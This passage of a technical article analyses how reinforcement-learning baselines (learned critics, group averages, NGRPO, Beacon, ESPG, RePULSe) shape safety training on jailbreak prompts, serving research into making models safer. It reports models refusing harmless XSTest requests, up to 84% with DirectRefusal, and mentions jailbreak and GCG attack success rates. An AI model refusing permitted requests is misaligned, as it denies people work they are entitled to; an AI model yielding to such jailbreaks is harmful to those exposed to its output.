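Aₜ = δₜ + λ · δₜ₊₁ + λ² · δₜ₊₂ + …

This assumes that the reward arrives only at the end and leaves out a discount factor that language-model trainers usually set to 1. λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 0, a token's advantage is the immediate change in the prediction. At λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, which leaves R − V(sₜ), the final reward minus the prediction before that token. Lambert gives 0.95 as a common default for language models.

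### Where the pressure falls within an answer

Suppose every answer to a jailbreak prompt consists of an opening, which either complies or refuses, and the rest of the text. The expected reward is −0.9. An accurate critic's prediction falls to −0.99 after a compliant opening and rises to −0.05 after a refusal. The table shows the advantages at λ = 0, next to the single advantage the whole answer would get with a baseline of −0.9.

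| Answer | Opening | Rest of the answer | Whole answer, baseline −0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies, ends harmful | −0.09 | −0.01 | −0.1 |
| Refuses, ends safe | +0.85 | +0.05 | +0.9 |
| Refuses, then gives the instructions anyway | +0.85 | −0.95 | −0.1 |

In the first two rows, the critic puts nearly all the training pressure on the opening, which determines the outcome. A group average would give every word of the refusal, including stock phrases that don't affect safety, an advantage of about +0.9.

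The third row shows a penalty that per-prompt baselines seemed to have removed. After a refusal, a safe ending is the normal outcome, so the critic gives the harmful continuation almost the full penalty. At λ = 1, the openings get advantages of −0.1, +0.9 and −0.1, while those of the remaining text stay the same. The model therefore still gets a large penalty for abandoning its refusal and no credit for refusing first.

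A learned critic and a prompt-level baseline give the same expected update, because the cancellation proof applies at each token separately. After a refusal opening, the chance of a harmful ending is 0.05, and the expected push on the harmful continuation's logit is −0.0475 with either baseline. With the critic, most of that push comes from large penalties on the rare harmful endings, while with the prompt-level baseline, most of it comes from rewarding the common safe ones. An accurate critic can reduce noise, since it doesn't reinforce or discourage words that had no effect on the outcome.

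### All-harmful groups and unfamiliar jailbreaks

When all the answers in a group are equally harmful, a group average gives no update. A critic's advantages are zero in that case only if it predicts the reward exactly. With an accurate critic and λ = 1, each harmful answer to the prompt above has an advantage of −0.1 at its opening, so training discourages compliance even when every answer in the group is harmful.

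An accurate learned critic behaves only slightly differently from a group average. In the two-answer example at a harm rate of 0.9, when every answer in a group is harmful, the average push on the harmful logit is −0.01 with the critic, zero with a group average, and −0.10 with a fixed penalty. At a harm rate of 0.99, the critic's push shrinks to −0.0001.

The difference between a learned critic and a group average is larger when the critic has not yet learned to recognize a jailbreak. Suppose red-teamers add a prompt with a new disguise, and the critic predicts −0.1 because the model usually refuses requests that look similar, but the model actually answers this one harmfully 90% of the time. The table shows how the two-answer example changes as the critic's prediction approaches the true value.

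| Critic's prediction | Harmful answer | Safe answer | Push from penalizing harm | Push from rewarding safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | −0.9 | +0.1 | −0.081 | −0.009 |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.045 | −0.045 |
| −0.9 | −0.1 | +0.9 | −0.009 | −0.081 |

The total is −0.09 in every row. At first, the critic treats the new jailbreak almost as a fixed penalty would. As it learns, the penalty fades and the credit for safe answers grows. (RePO is an exception, because its cost term gives safe answers no credit.)

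An uninformed critic therefore shares the strengths and weaknesses of a fixed penalty, including the risk of moving probability from one harmful answer to another. It also makes updates noisier when the harmful answers are diverse. In the earlier example with 900 harmful answers and 100 safe ones, a prediction of −0.1 gives a variance of about 0.73, compared with 0.09 for an accurate critic.

A critic can also predict too low a reward, even one below the possible range. If it predicted −1.2 on a prompt where harmful answers score −1, every harmful answer would have an advantage of +0.2, and training on an all-harmful group would make the sampled answers more likely. Safe answers would have an advantage of +1.2, which would keep the average update correct, but on a prompt with a harm rate of 0.99 the model might not produce one for a long time. A group average cannot give every answer in a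 group a positive advantage, because the group's advantages always sum to zero.

### When critic error biases the update

At λ = 1, a critic's mistakes, however large, add noise but do not change the expected update. Schulman and colleagues prove this with the same cancellation argument. The result requires that the critic has not yet trained on the current batch. If it had memorized the reward of each answer in that batch, all the prediction changes could be zero, which would make the update zero. Their algorithm therefore updates the policy before the critic.

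With λ below 1, errors can also bias the update, because the advantage then relies partly on later predictions. If a critic predicts the right average for a prompt but never changes its prediction while the model writes, only the last token, where the reward arrives, has a nonzero δ. Each token's advantage is then that final δ multiplied by λ once for every token that follows it.

Suppose refusals are 20 tokens long, harmful answers are 500 tokens long, and the first token decides which one the model writes. With λ = 0.95, a refusal's first token keeps 38% of its proper advantage, and a harmful answer's first token keeps almost none.

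| Harm rate | Advantage of refusal's first token | Advantage of harmful answer's first token | Push on harmful opening | Unbiased push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.04 | about 0 | −0.003 | −0.09 |
| 0.9 | +0.34 | about 0 | −0.031 | −0.09 |

The pressure falls to about a third of its proper value on the jailbreak prompt and to about 4% on the easy one. The easy prompt loses more because its pressure comes mainly from penalizing harmful answers, which are the long ones. This kind of critic error can weaken safety training considerably, but in this example it does the least damage on the prompts with the highest harm rates. An accurate critic would avoid the problem at any λ, because its prediction would jump as soon as the model refused or complied.

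The same problem has appeared in long mathematical reasoning. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) attributes PPO's failures there to a poorly initialized critic and a reward signal that decays over long answers. Its method, VC-PPO, pretrains the critic and uses separate values of λ for the critic and the policy. *VAPO* (2025), which builds on it, explains that a reward model makes a poor initial critic because the two have different objectives. It therefore samples answers from a fixed policy and trains the critic on their final rewards before reinforcement learning begins. Safety training could have a similar mismatch if the critic starts as a copy of the reward model.

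VC-PPO sets λ to 1 when training the critic, so that the final reward reaches every token at full strength, but keeps it at 0.95 when computing the policy's advantages. *Le Critique* advises against lower values of λ in language-model training generally, because of the bias they introduce. Schulman and colleagues found that values between about 0.9 and 0.99 usually worked best for simulated robots. Their results are less applicable to language models, which often receive a reward only once, after hundreds or thousands of tokens.

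### How accurate critics are in practice

The most detailed measurements come from mathematics. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) took partial solutions written by a 7-billion-parameter model, sampled 256 continuations from each reasoning step, and used the average reward as the true value. They counted a critic's prediction as correct if it was within 0.05 of that value. Accuracy started low and rose to only about 65% during PPO training. The critic often gave high values to steps from which the model almost never reached the right answer. When asked to choose the best of five possible next steps, the critic did little better than chance for most of training.

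The critic's errors also grew as solutions progressed. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that it relied on memorization for the early steps, which resemble its training data, and could not generalize to the more varied later ones. The errors affected training as well, since the models solved more test problems when the researchers replaced the critic's predictions with averages over nine sampled continuations and kept PPO's other settings.

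Yet these critics looked well trained by the usual measure, explained variance, which was between 0.7 and 0.9. A critic can score well on this measure just by learning which prompts are hard. If half the prompts in a safety dataset had a harm rate of 0.01 and the other half 0.99, a critic that predicted each prompt's harm rate and never updated its prediction during an answer would explain 96% of the variance in reward. This critic would give the same baselines as an ideal group average.

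Later work suggests that many critics end up close to this. In *Hista and Numca*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) froze a 1.5-billion-parameter model and trained only its critic, then compared its predictions with values estimated from 20 continuations. The table gives the average error on intermediate steps from about 1,000 mathematics problems.

| Estimate | λ = 0.95 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Critic, problems not in its training data | 0.169 | 0.161 |
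| Critic, problems it had trained on | 0.158 | 0.152 |
| Average of 40 answers to the same problem | 0.164 | 0.164 |

(The group average does not use λ, so its error is the same in both columns.)

Even on familiar problems, the critic was barely more accurate than the group average, and its predictions were nearly identical to the average. On science questions, the critic's error was 0.220 on unfamiliar questions and 0.198 on familiar ones, compared with 0.215 for the group average. Some of the error in every row comes from the reference values, because estimating a value from 20 continuations gives an average error of about 0.09 when the true value is 0.5.

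In the first row, the critic did about as well as an average of 40 answers to each problem without having trained on those problems, so it must have learned to judge difficulty from the text. A new jailbreak that resembles old ones may therefore receive the large initial penalty only briefly, or not at all. The penalty should last longer for a jailbreak whose disguise is unlike anything in the training data.

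*Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "value flattening" for the same weakness. In training runs with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the true chance of success often changed sharply between neighboring reasoning steps while the critic's prediction hardly changed. Over training, the critic got better at distinguishing good answers from bad ones, but its predictions varied less within each answer. The effect also appeared in simulated mazes, and larger mazes made the critic's predictions smoother and less accurate.

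Their explanation begins with the critic's training loss. Because every token in an answer has the same target, the average squared error splits into two parts:

average of (V(sₜ) − R)² = (V̄ − R)² + variance of V(sₜ) within the answer

where V̄ is the critic's average prediction over the answer. The second term penalizes any change in the prediction. This cannot be the full cause, because the same loss, averaged over enough answers, is lowest when the critic predicts the true expected reward at every token, jumps included. The other part of their explanation is that neighboring tokens have almost the same preceding text, so they produce nearly identical updates to the critic and pull its predictions together.

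Training the critic on only three widely spaced tokens per answer improved the language model's results and reduced the critic's error by 36% when measured 30% of the way through the answer, 11% at 60%, and 21% at 90%. A different approach is a generative critic, which works out its estimate in text. In *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), a model trained with a generative critic outperformed one trained with VC-PPO. VC-PPO had an early lead over GRPO and leave-one-out averages but finished only slightly ahead of them.

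These measurements cover mathematics, science questions and a toy maze, so they do not show how accurate critics are on jailbreak prompts. Refusals could be easier for a critic to predict, because the opening words often reveal the outcome, whereas an error in a proof can be hard to spot. Prediction is probably harder with reasoning models, which may reason at length about a harmful request before complying or refusing. If a critic's estimates barely change within a response to a safety prompt, then at λ = 1 it behaves much like a group average, except that it still slightly penalizes groups in which every response is harmful.

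### PPO and leave-one-out averages on safety data

*RED* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) includes an early comparison on safety data. The paper proposes spreading a reward model's score over the tokens of an answer, and it also reports ordinary PPO and leave-one-out runs on the Safe RLHF dataset. The main comparison used LLaMA-7B and a combined reward equal to half the difference between the helpfulness score and the cost. A third method, from Safe RLHF, added a cost critic and an adjustable multiplier. The table shows the share of safe answers according to the cost model, and how often GPT-4 preferred each model's answers to the starting model's.

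| Method | Safe answers | GPT-4: better | GPT-4: worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 45.1% | – | – |
| PPO, combined reward | 50.3% | 32.0% | 23.0% |
| Leave-one-out, combined reward | 44.2% | 28.5% | 27.0% |
| PPO with cost critic and multiplier | 67.2% | 49.5% | 22.0% |

With the combined reward, PPO made the model somewhat safer, but leave-one-out averages did not. The third PPO run also changed how training balanced helpfulness against harm, so it is not a fair comparison.

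The first two runs are more closely matched, but they still differ in more than the critic. The paper lists four answers per prompt for leave-one-out and two for the LLaMA-7B safety runs in general, so the methods may have used different numbers of samples. PPO also had its own limit on each update and a λ of 0.95. The paper gives no error ranges for the safety results, and no leave-one-out result on this dataset for its second model, LLaMA3-8B.

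The leave-one-out runs also learned less on a task unrelated to safety. On a question-answering dataset, PPO raised LLaMA-7B's average reward from −1.85 to 1.46, while leave-one-out raised it only to −0.08. The safety gap may therefore come from slower learning in general, perhaps because of the settings, rather than from a particular difficulty with harmful requests.

The multiplier's effect also depended on the model. Compared with the combined reward, it raised the share of safe answers by 17 percentage points on LLaMA-7B but lowered it by 7 points on LLaMA3-8B. These results cover two setups from 2024, and both models are now very old. Li, Li and colleagues also did not group their results by initial harm rate, so the results cannot show whether a critic helps on the jailbreak prompts that a model nearly always answers harmfully.

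## Methods for prompts where every sampled answer is harmful

When every sampled answer to a prompt is harmful, a learned critic baseline produces a small update and a group-average baseline produces none. Some methods change how the trainer samples or scores the model's own answers, while others show the model a safe answer that it was unlikely to write. Methods that keep the expected gradient the same can make updates steadier or more frequent, but the average push toward safe answers stays weak when the harm rate is near 1. Strengthening that push requires changing the objective.

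Researchers developed most of these methods for mathematics, where the equivalent problem is a question that the model gets wrong every time.

### Sampling more answers

Larger groups keep the direction of the expected gradient, but uniform groups become rarer only slowly as group size grows. In *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025), nearly 45% of groups of 16 answers to mathematics problems were entirely wrong early in training, and about 35% still were at the end. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 190 problems on which a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model was always right or always wrong in 512 attempts. The KL penalty dominated the updates on these problems. A jailbreak prompt with a harm rate of 0.999 would have a 60% chance of producing 512 harmful answers in a row.

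Trainers can also give some prompts larger groups than others. *C-GRPO* (2026) does this, then subtracts each group's average reward and standardizes the results over the whole batch. An all-harmful group with equal rewards still gets advantages of zero. Because the loss averages over answers rather than prompts, a group of 16 has about twice the weight of a group of eight. Giving jailbreak prompts larger groups would therefore increase their weight in the objective.

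Another approach is to make the samples more varied. *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) adjusts the sampling temperature for each prompt according to its history, to get a signal from prompts that no longer provide one. A higher temperature makes unlikely answers more likely. In the two-answer example at a harm rate of 0.99, doubling the temperature raises the safe answer's share of samples from 1% to about 9%, and raises the chance that a group of eight contains both answers from 8% to 53%.

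These samples no longer follow the model's own probabilities. Without a correction for this difference, the expected push on the harmful answer's logit grows from −0.0099 to about −0.083 with a leave-one-out average. A full correction restores the original −0.0099. Omitting the correction therefore changes the objective, which is useful in this case. The benefit disappears if the model has one stock refusal and 990 equally likely harmful answers, because doubling the temperature then cuts the refusal's share to 0.3%. The method was tested on mathematics, so its effect on refusals of harmless requests is unknown.

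### Remembered and batch-wide baselines

*Single-stream Policy Optimization* replaces the group of sampled answers with a running estimate of each prompt's success rate, so the trainer needs only one answer per visit. Old results count for less as the model changes, losing half their weight when the KL divergence between the current model and the one that last answered the prompt reaches a set value.

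The estimate comes from earlier visits to the prompt, so it does not depend on the new answer, and subtracting it leaves the expected gradient unchanged. With a remembered baseline of −0.9, a harmful answer has an advantage of −0.1 even if every answer in the current batch is harmful. An accurate critic would give the same small penalty, and an outdated estimate has the same effects as a critic's wrong prediction.

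The method also samples prompts with high learning potential more often, which changes the objective. If a trainer measured that potential by how much a prompt's rewards vary, it would sample prompts with harm rates near 0.5 most often and those with rates near 1 least often.

Averaging rewards over the whole batch, rather than per prompt, gives a much larger penalty to groups in which every answer is harmful. *REINFORCE++* (2025) argues that standardizing over a batch of about 1,000 answers is effectively unbiased, because the batch's mean and standard deviation are then nearly constant. The expected update on a jailbreak prompt is therefore as weak relative to other prompts as it was before. Like a fixed penalty, the larger penalty can mostly move probability from one harmful answer to another.

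### Creating an advantage in uniform groups

An all-harmful group would have a non-zero advantage if it contained one safe answer. Nan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *NGRPO*, pretend that it does. They add an imagined answer with the highest possible reward to every group before computing the mean and standard deviation:

A′ᵢ = (rᵢ − μ′) / σ′

μ′ and σ′ cover the G real rewards and the imagined one. The model never sees any text for the imagined answer. If all eight real answers score −1 and the imagined one scores 0, then μ′ is −0.89, σ′ is 0.31 and each harmful answer has an advantage of −0.35.

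Without division by the group's standard deviation, the imagined answer changes the size of the expected gradient but not its direction. It leaves 8/9 of the gradient on every prompt, compared with 7/8 for a plain group average. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the result depend on the group's mix of answers. With seven harmful answers and one safe one, standard GRPO gives advantages of −0.38 and +2.65, while NGRPO gives −0.53 and +1.87.

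This is a poor trade for jailbreak prompts. In the two-answer example, nearly all the pressure at a harm rate of 0.99 comes from rewarding the rare safe answer, and NGRPO cuts that reward by 29%. The penalty that NGRPO adds in all-harmful groups does not make up for this cut, because penalizing an answer that already has 99% of the probability barely moves its logit.

| Harm rate | Average push, standard GRPO | Average push, NGRPO |
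|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | −0.210 | −0.186 |
| 0.99 | −0.026 | −0.022 |

NGRPO's advantages always sum to less than zero when a group contains a harmful answer, which makes the model's outputs more varied. To keep training stable, Nan and colleagues allow larger changes for positive advantages than for negative ones. In their tests on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, NGRPO's first-attempt accuracy on AIME 2025 was 10.9%, compared with 10.0% for GRPO. With 256 attempts, NGRPO solved 60% of the problems and GRPO solved 53%, a difference of two problems out of 30. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* also adds imagined rewards and reports 58% to 63% less advantage collapse than GRPO. Adding imagined rewards lowers that measure almost automatically, whether or not they guide the model toward better answers.

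Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *No Prompt Left Behind*, leave mixed groups alone and write a separate rule for uniform ones, which made up 30% to 99% of the prompts in their batches. Their method, RL-ZVP, sets the advantage of each token from its entropy H, a measure of how uncertain the model was about what to write there:

- if every answer is correct, the advantage is α · H
- if every answer is wrong, it is −α · (H_max − H)

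H_max is the highest token entropy in the answer, and α sets the overall strength. In wrong answers, the penalty falls mainly on low-entropy tokens, to preserve exploration at high-entropy ones. The extra advantages change the objective because, unlike a baseline, they don't cancel in expectation.

If a model has a 99% chance of starting to comply with a jailbreak prompt, the rule would apply nearly the full penalty to that opening. But if a reasoning model reaches a point where it is equally likely to refuse or comply, the penalty there would be smaller, even though an update at that point could change the outcome most. The rule also keeps rewarding refusals after the model has learned to refuse every time, which might make it refuse harmless requests that look similar.

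Le and colleagues report that RL-ZVP raised average accuracy over GRPO by 2.8 percentage points for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 5.2 points for an 8-billion-parameter one. On most benchmarks, it also beat versions of GRPO that discard uniform groups, even when those versions sampled three to five times as many answers. Other researchers found much smaller gains in *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), where adding RL-ZVP to their own version of GRPO raised the average score on text tasks from 28.7 to 29.0 for a 0.8-billion-parameter model and from 47.4 to 47.5 for a 2-billion-parameter one.

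Some ties also arise because different rewards cancel when the trainer adds them up. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) standardizes each reward separately, as Girgis and colleagues do, and then standardizes the totals over the batch. This preserves differences that the sum would hide, but it changes the objective. The method cannot create a safety signal when every answer has the same safety score.

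GDPO does not break every tie between different answers. Liu and colleagues give the example of three answers that score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on another. They write that GDPO would give these answers non-zero advantages, but with equal weights the two sets of standardized scores are opposites, so they sum to zero. A refusal that scores 1 for safety and 0 for helpfulness would likewise tie with a harmful answer that scores 0 and 1, unless the trainer gave safety more weight.

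### Training on a safe reference answer

Supervised training avoids the sampling problem because the trainer supplies the answer. In the two-answer example at a harm rate of 0.99, it pushes on the harmful logit about 38 times as hard as standard GRPO does on average. However, it trains the model to imitate a given text rather than to maximize reward, so the results depend on where the text comes from.

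In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) have the model write its own reference answers. Before each harmful prompt, they add an instruction that labels the prompt harmful and tells the model to refuse. A frozen copy of the model then writes its reasoning and answer, and a safety classifier discards anything unsafe. For benign prompts, the copy answers without the instruction. The researchers then train the model on all the accepted answers, leaving the instruction out.

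Among target distributions that contain only accepted answers, the closest to the original model in KL divergence is the model's own accepted answers in their natural proportions. Sampling these directly takes many attempts on jailbreak prompts, since a model with a harm rate of 0.99 writes about 100 answers for each safe one. Adding an instruction to the prompt makes safe answers more common but also changes their proportions, so the resulting target may not be the closest one.

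On Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model tested, harmful answers on WildJailbreak fell from 53% to 38%. The method was safer than GRPO and took about a seventh of the time, with similar reasoning scores. Refusals of harmless requests on XSTest, a benchmark of requests that may sound dangerous, rose only from 5.2% to 6.4%.

Other reference answers can cause far more over-refusal. DirectRefusal, which trains a model to refuse without reasoning first, raised the refusal rate on XSTest to 84% for the same model and from 0.8% to 32% for Qwen3-4B.

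### Beacon

Chen and colleagues combine reference answers with reinforcement learning in a method called Beacon. It has four parts:

- **A filter.** The trainer sorts a group by advantage, pairs the highest with the lowest, the second highest with the second lowest and so on, and keeps the 75% of pairs with the largest gaps. In a group of eight, this drops two answers.
- **Safe references.** On every harmful prompt, whether or not the group is all-harmful, the trainer also trains the model on a safe answer from the ThinkSafe data.
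- **Separate rewards.** Only safety counts on harmful prompts, while helpfulness also counts on benign ones.
- **An extra KL penalty on benign prompts.** This holds the model close to its original behavior on ordinary requests.

The filter and the references both change the objective. In a group with one safe answer and seven harmful ones, the filter keeps the safe answer and drops two harmful ones, which shifts the update toward rewarding safety. In a group with one harmful answer, the filter shifts the update toward penalizing harm. If all eight rewards are equal, the filter has no reward differences to use, and only the reference answer gives the update a direction.

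The table shows results for Qwen3-8B. Safety error is the average of four rates: harmful answers on HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak, and refusals of harmless requests on XSTest.

| Training | HarmBench, harmful | WildJailbreak, harmful | XSTest, refused | Safety error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1% | 38.4% | 0.4% | 19.6% |
| GRPO | 27.7% | 30.1% | 2.0% | 15.5% |
| NGRPO | 27.1% | 32.3% | 2.4% | 16.1% |
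| GDPO | 28.7% | 31.5% | 1.6% | 16.1% |
| Supervised training, then GRPO | 23.2% | 23.2% | 1.6% | 12.5% |
| ThinkSafe | 9.1% | 7.4% | 1.2% | 4.5% |
| Beacon | 4.0% | 2.0% | 1.2% | 1.9% |

NGRPO and GDPO did no better than GRPO. For NGRPO, this fits the two-answer calculation, in which penalizing all-harmful groups slightly weakened the total push toward safety. None of the methods in the table made the model refuse many harmless requests. XSTest has 250 harmless requests, so the difference between 1.2% and 2.4% is three requests.

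Chen and colleagues also ran four automated jailbreak methods on 300 harmful requests from HarmBench. The attacks succeeded on average 1.3% of the time against Beacon, compared with 6.6% against ThinkSafe and 11.8% against GRPO. When the main evaluation was repeated, Beacon's safety error was 2.1% according to GPT-6 and 1.9% according to human annotators.

The results were less uniform on distilled DeepSeek-R1 models. On the 7-billion-parameter version, Beacon gave harmful answers to 30.9% of HarmBench prompts, hardly fewer than GRPO's 31.9%. On the 8-billion-parameter version, GRPO's rate was lower than Beacon's (18.8% against 20.9%), but GRPO refused 25.6% of the harmless requests on XSTest, compared with 0.4% for Beacon.

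### Beacon without its reference answers

Chen and colleagues argue that Beacon succeeds partly because its references restore a signal GRPO had lost. They tested this on Qwen3-8B by removing parts of the method.

| Parts used | Safety error | XSTest, refused |
|---|---|---|
| Filter only | 5.2% | 10.2% |
| Filter and references | 2.4% | 14.4% |
| All except the references | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| All except the filter | 5.4% | 1.4% |
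| All except the separate rewards | 2.0% | 7.8% |
| All except the extra KL penalty | 2.3% | 6.6% |
| All four | 1.9% | 1.2% |

(The second row contains an error or uses a different average, because a refusal rate of 14.4% would by itself contribute 3.6 points to a four-part average.)

Without the references, the error was 4.7%, so about 11 of the 14 percentage points between GRPO and Beacon remained. The other three parts cannot create a contrast between equally harmful answers, which suggests that lost signals on all-harmful groups were not the main reason for GRPO's poor result. Removing the filter, which only discards answers, increased the error slightly more than removing the references did.

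The researchers also cite the share of safe answers to harmful prompts during training, which rose from 24% to 50% when they added references to the filter. But the version with no references also reached 50%, so the separate rewards and the extra KL penalty can produce the same rise.

A likely reason is that few groups had equal rewards. The preliminary runs in which half the groups were all-harmful used only two scores, safe and unsafe. Beacon's reward model uses a continuous scale, so a group of eight harmful answers usually still produces an update, which favors the least unsafe answers. This could gradually make the model safer if those answers resemble refusals.

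The paper's own measure of a lost signal supports this. An all-harmful group counts as collapsed if no advantage in it is above 0.05 in absolute value. Standardized advantages have an average square of 1, so a group can meet this condition only if its scores are almost exactly equal.

It is still odd that the filter alone would cut the error from 15.5% to 5.2% by discarding a quarter of the answers. The ablation has no row with all four parts removed, so part of that reduction may come from other differences between the filtered run and the GRPO baseline, such as the reward.

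ThinkSafe reached 4.5% with supervised training alone, about the same as Beacon without references. Both supervised training and reinforcement learning can therefore remove most of the harm on these benchmarks. Combining them can remove more, but supervised training followed by ordinary GRPO ended at 12.5%. If that supervised stage used the ThinkSafe data, as Beacon did, GRPO may have undone much of the stage's benefit.

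The lost-signal explanation therefore has a smaller role. Adding references to the other three parts lowered the error by 2.8 points, and some of that may come from prompts the model had always answered harmfully. The rest could come from better examples on ordinary prompts, because Beacon uses references on all harmful prompts. Results grouped by each prompt's initial harm rate would separate these two effects, but Chen and colleagues report only averages.

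### Comparing altered copies of the model

Latif and colleagues got their best result with evolution strategies, which do not compare answers to the same prompt. At each step, their method, ESPG, makes 30 copies of the model, adds random noise to each copy's weights, and has each copy answer ten prompts once. It then standardizes the copies' average rewards and moves the model toward the noise that scored well:

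new weights = old weights + α · g − α · k · (old weights − starting weights)

Here α is the step size, and g is the sum of each copy's noise weighted by that copy's standardized reward, divided by 30. The last term pulls the model back toward its starting weights with strength k.

The method can still update the weights when all the answers to one jailbreak prompt receive the same reward. But it estimates how average reward changes with the weights, so here too a prompt contributes little if small weight changes hardly affect its harm rate. Apart from the pull toward the starting weights, the objective is close to the original objective averaged over small random changes to the model.

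The researchers also gave the model a safety instruction during training, much as Lee and colleagues did when generating their reference answers. In an exploratory run without the instruction, the unsafe rate was between 16% and 21% over the first 50 steps. The starting model, VibeThinker-3B, had an unsafe rate of 15.4% in the main test. The exploratory run was too short to compare fairly with the final model, which came from step 150.

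ESPG reached its unsafe rate of 9.9% with only 30 training prompts. GRPO did worse on small sets of prompts. Its unsafe rate peaked at 23.7% in a run with 50 prompts, and was still 17.4% with 500 and 15.2% with 1,000.

The loss of training signal in groups where every answer gets the same reward could produce this pattern, but so could ordinary overfitting to a few prompts. There is also no documentation that the GRPO runs used matched seeds and budgets. In the main comparison, ESPG sampled 90,000 answers and GRPO sampled 19,200, although GRPO used slightly more computation by the researchers' estimate.

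Comparing ESPG with the same method without the pull toward the starting weights is more informative. Both methods compare copies rather than answers, so neither loses its signal in a uniform group. ESPG had an unsafe rate 3.8 points lower, a statistically clear difference, while the version without the pull was not clearly better than the starting model. In this run, keeping a signal in uniform groups was therefore not enough to clearly lower the unsafe rate, and the method also had to stay close to the starting weights.

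ESPG kept nearly all of the model's mathematical ability, with 92.5% accuracy on a 200-problem test, compared with 93.0% before training and 88.0% after GRPO. It is unknown whether ESPG made the model refuse more benign requests. The reward discouraged this, but Latif and colleagues acknowledge that they still need a separate test such as XSTest.

### When harmful answers are too rare to sample

Safety training also loses its signal when almost every sampled answer is safe. If a model answers a prompt safely 999 times in 1,000, 99.2% of groups of eight answers are entirely safe, so training rarely penalizes the harmful answers that remain. A model that serves billions of requests could still produce many harmful answers at that rate.

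*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* addresses this case with a method called RePULSe. It trains a second model to find bad answers that the main model might plausibly write. The target for the second model is

σ(y | x) ∝ π(y | x) · exp( −β · r(x, y) )

The target is the main model's distribution π with the probabilities of low-reward answers raised, more strongly for larger β, so it changes as the main model changes. The trainer draws answers from the second model, reweights them to match the target more closely, and lowers their probability under the main model. It also continues ordinary reinforcement learning on the main model's own answers, and a coefficient α sets the weight of the extra term.

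The extra term changes the objective by design. In the two-answer example with α = 0.1, suppose the second model finds the harmful answer every time.

| Harm rate | Push from ordinary training | Extra push from RePULSe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −0.001 | −0.100 |
| 0.99 | −0.010 | −0.001 |

RePULSe increases the training pressure against harmful answers about a hundredfold on prompts where those answers are rare. Penalizing more harmful answers adds little on a jailbreak prompt that nearly always succeeds, because the main model already produces plenty of them.

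In the first experiment, DistilGPT2 completed the phrase "This man is a" with at most two tokens, which let the researchers calculate the exact probability of an offensive completion. PPO and leave-one-out training lowered this probability quickly at first and then hardly at all. RePULSe kept lowering it and reached a far lower probability than either method, with nearly the same average reward.

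Larger experiments used models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters and a mix of 20,000 ordinary and adversarial prompts. An answer counted as bad if its reward fell below a very low threshold. All the methods had the same number of samples. RePULSe samples from two models, so it made half as many updates to the main model. It still achieved a better balance between average reward and the probability of bad answers. For the smaller model, this advantage appeared only where bad answers were already relatively rare.

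RePULSe also seemed better than the other methods at resisting GCG, an attack that searches for a string of tokens to append to a prompt. That test covered only ten prompts, and an attack counted as successful if any of 1,000 sampled answers was bad.

The advantage depended on training the main model until it had almost stopped improving. With weaker KL penalties, which left more room for improvement, ordinary methods with twice as many updates performed much better. The experiments measured average reward, not refusals of harmless requests, so they could have missed a model becoming more cautious. Developers would also have to secure the second model, because it is trained to produce the answers the main model should avoid.
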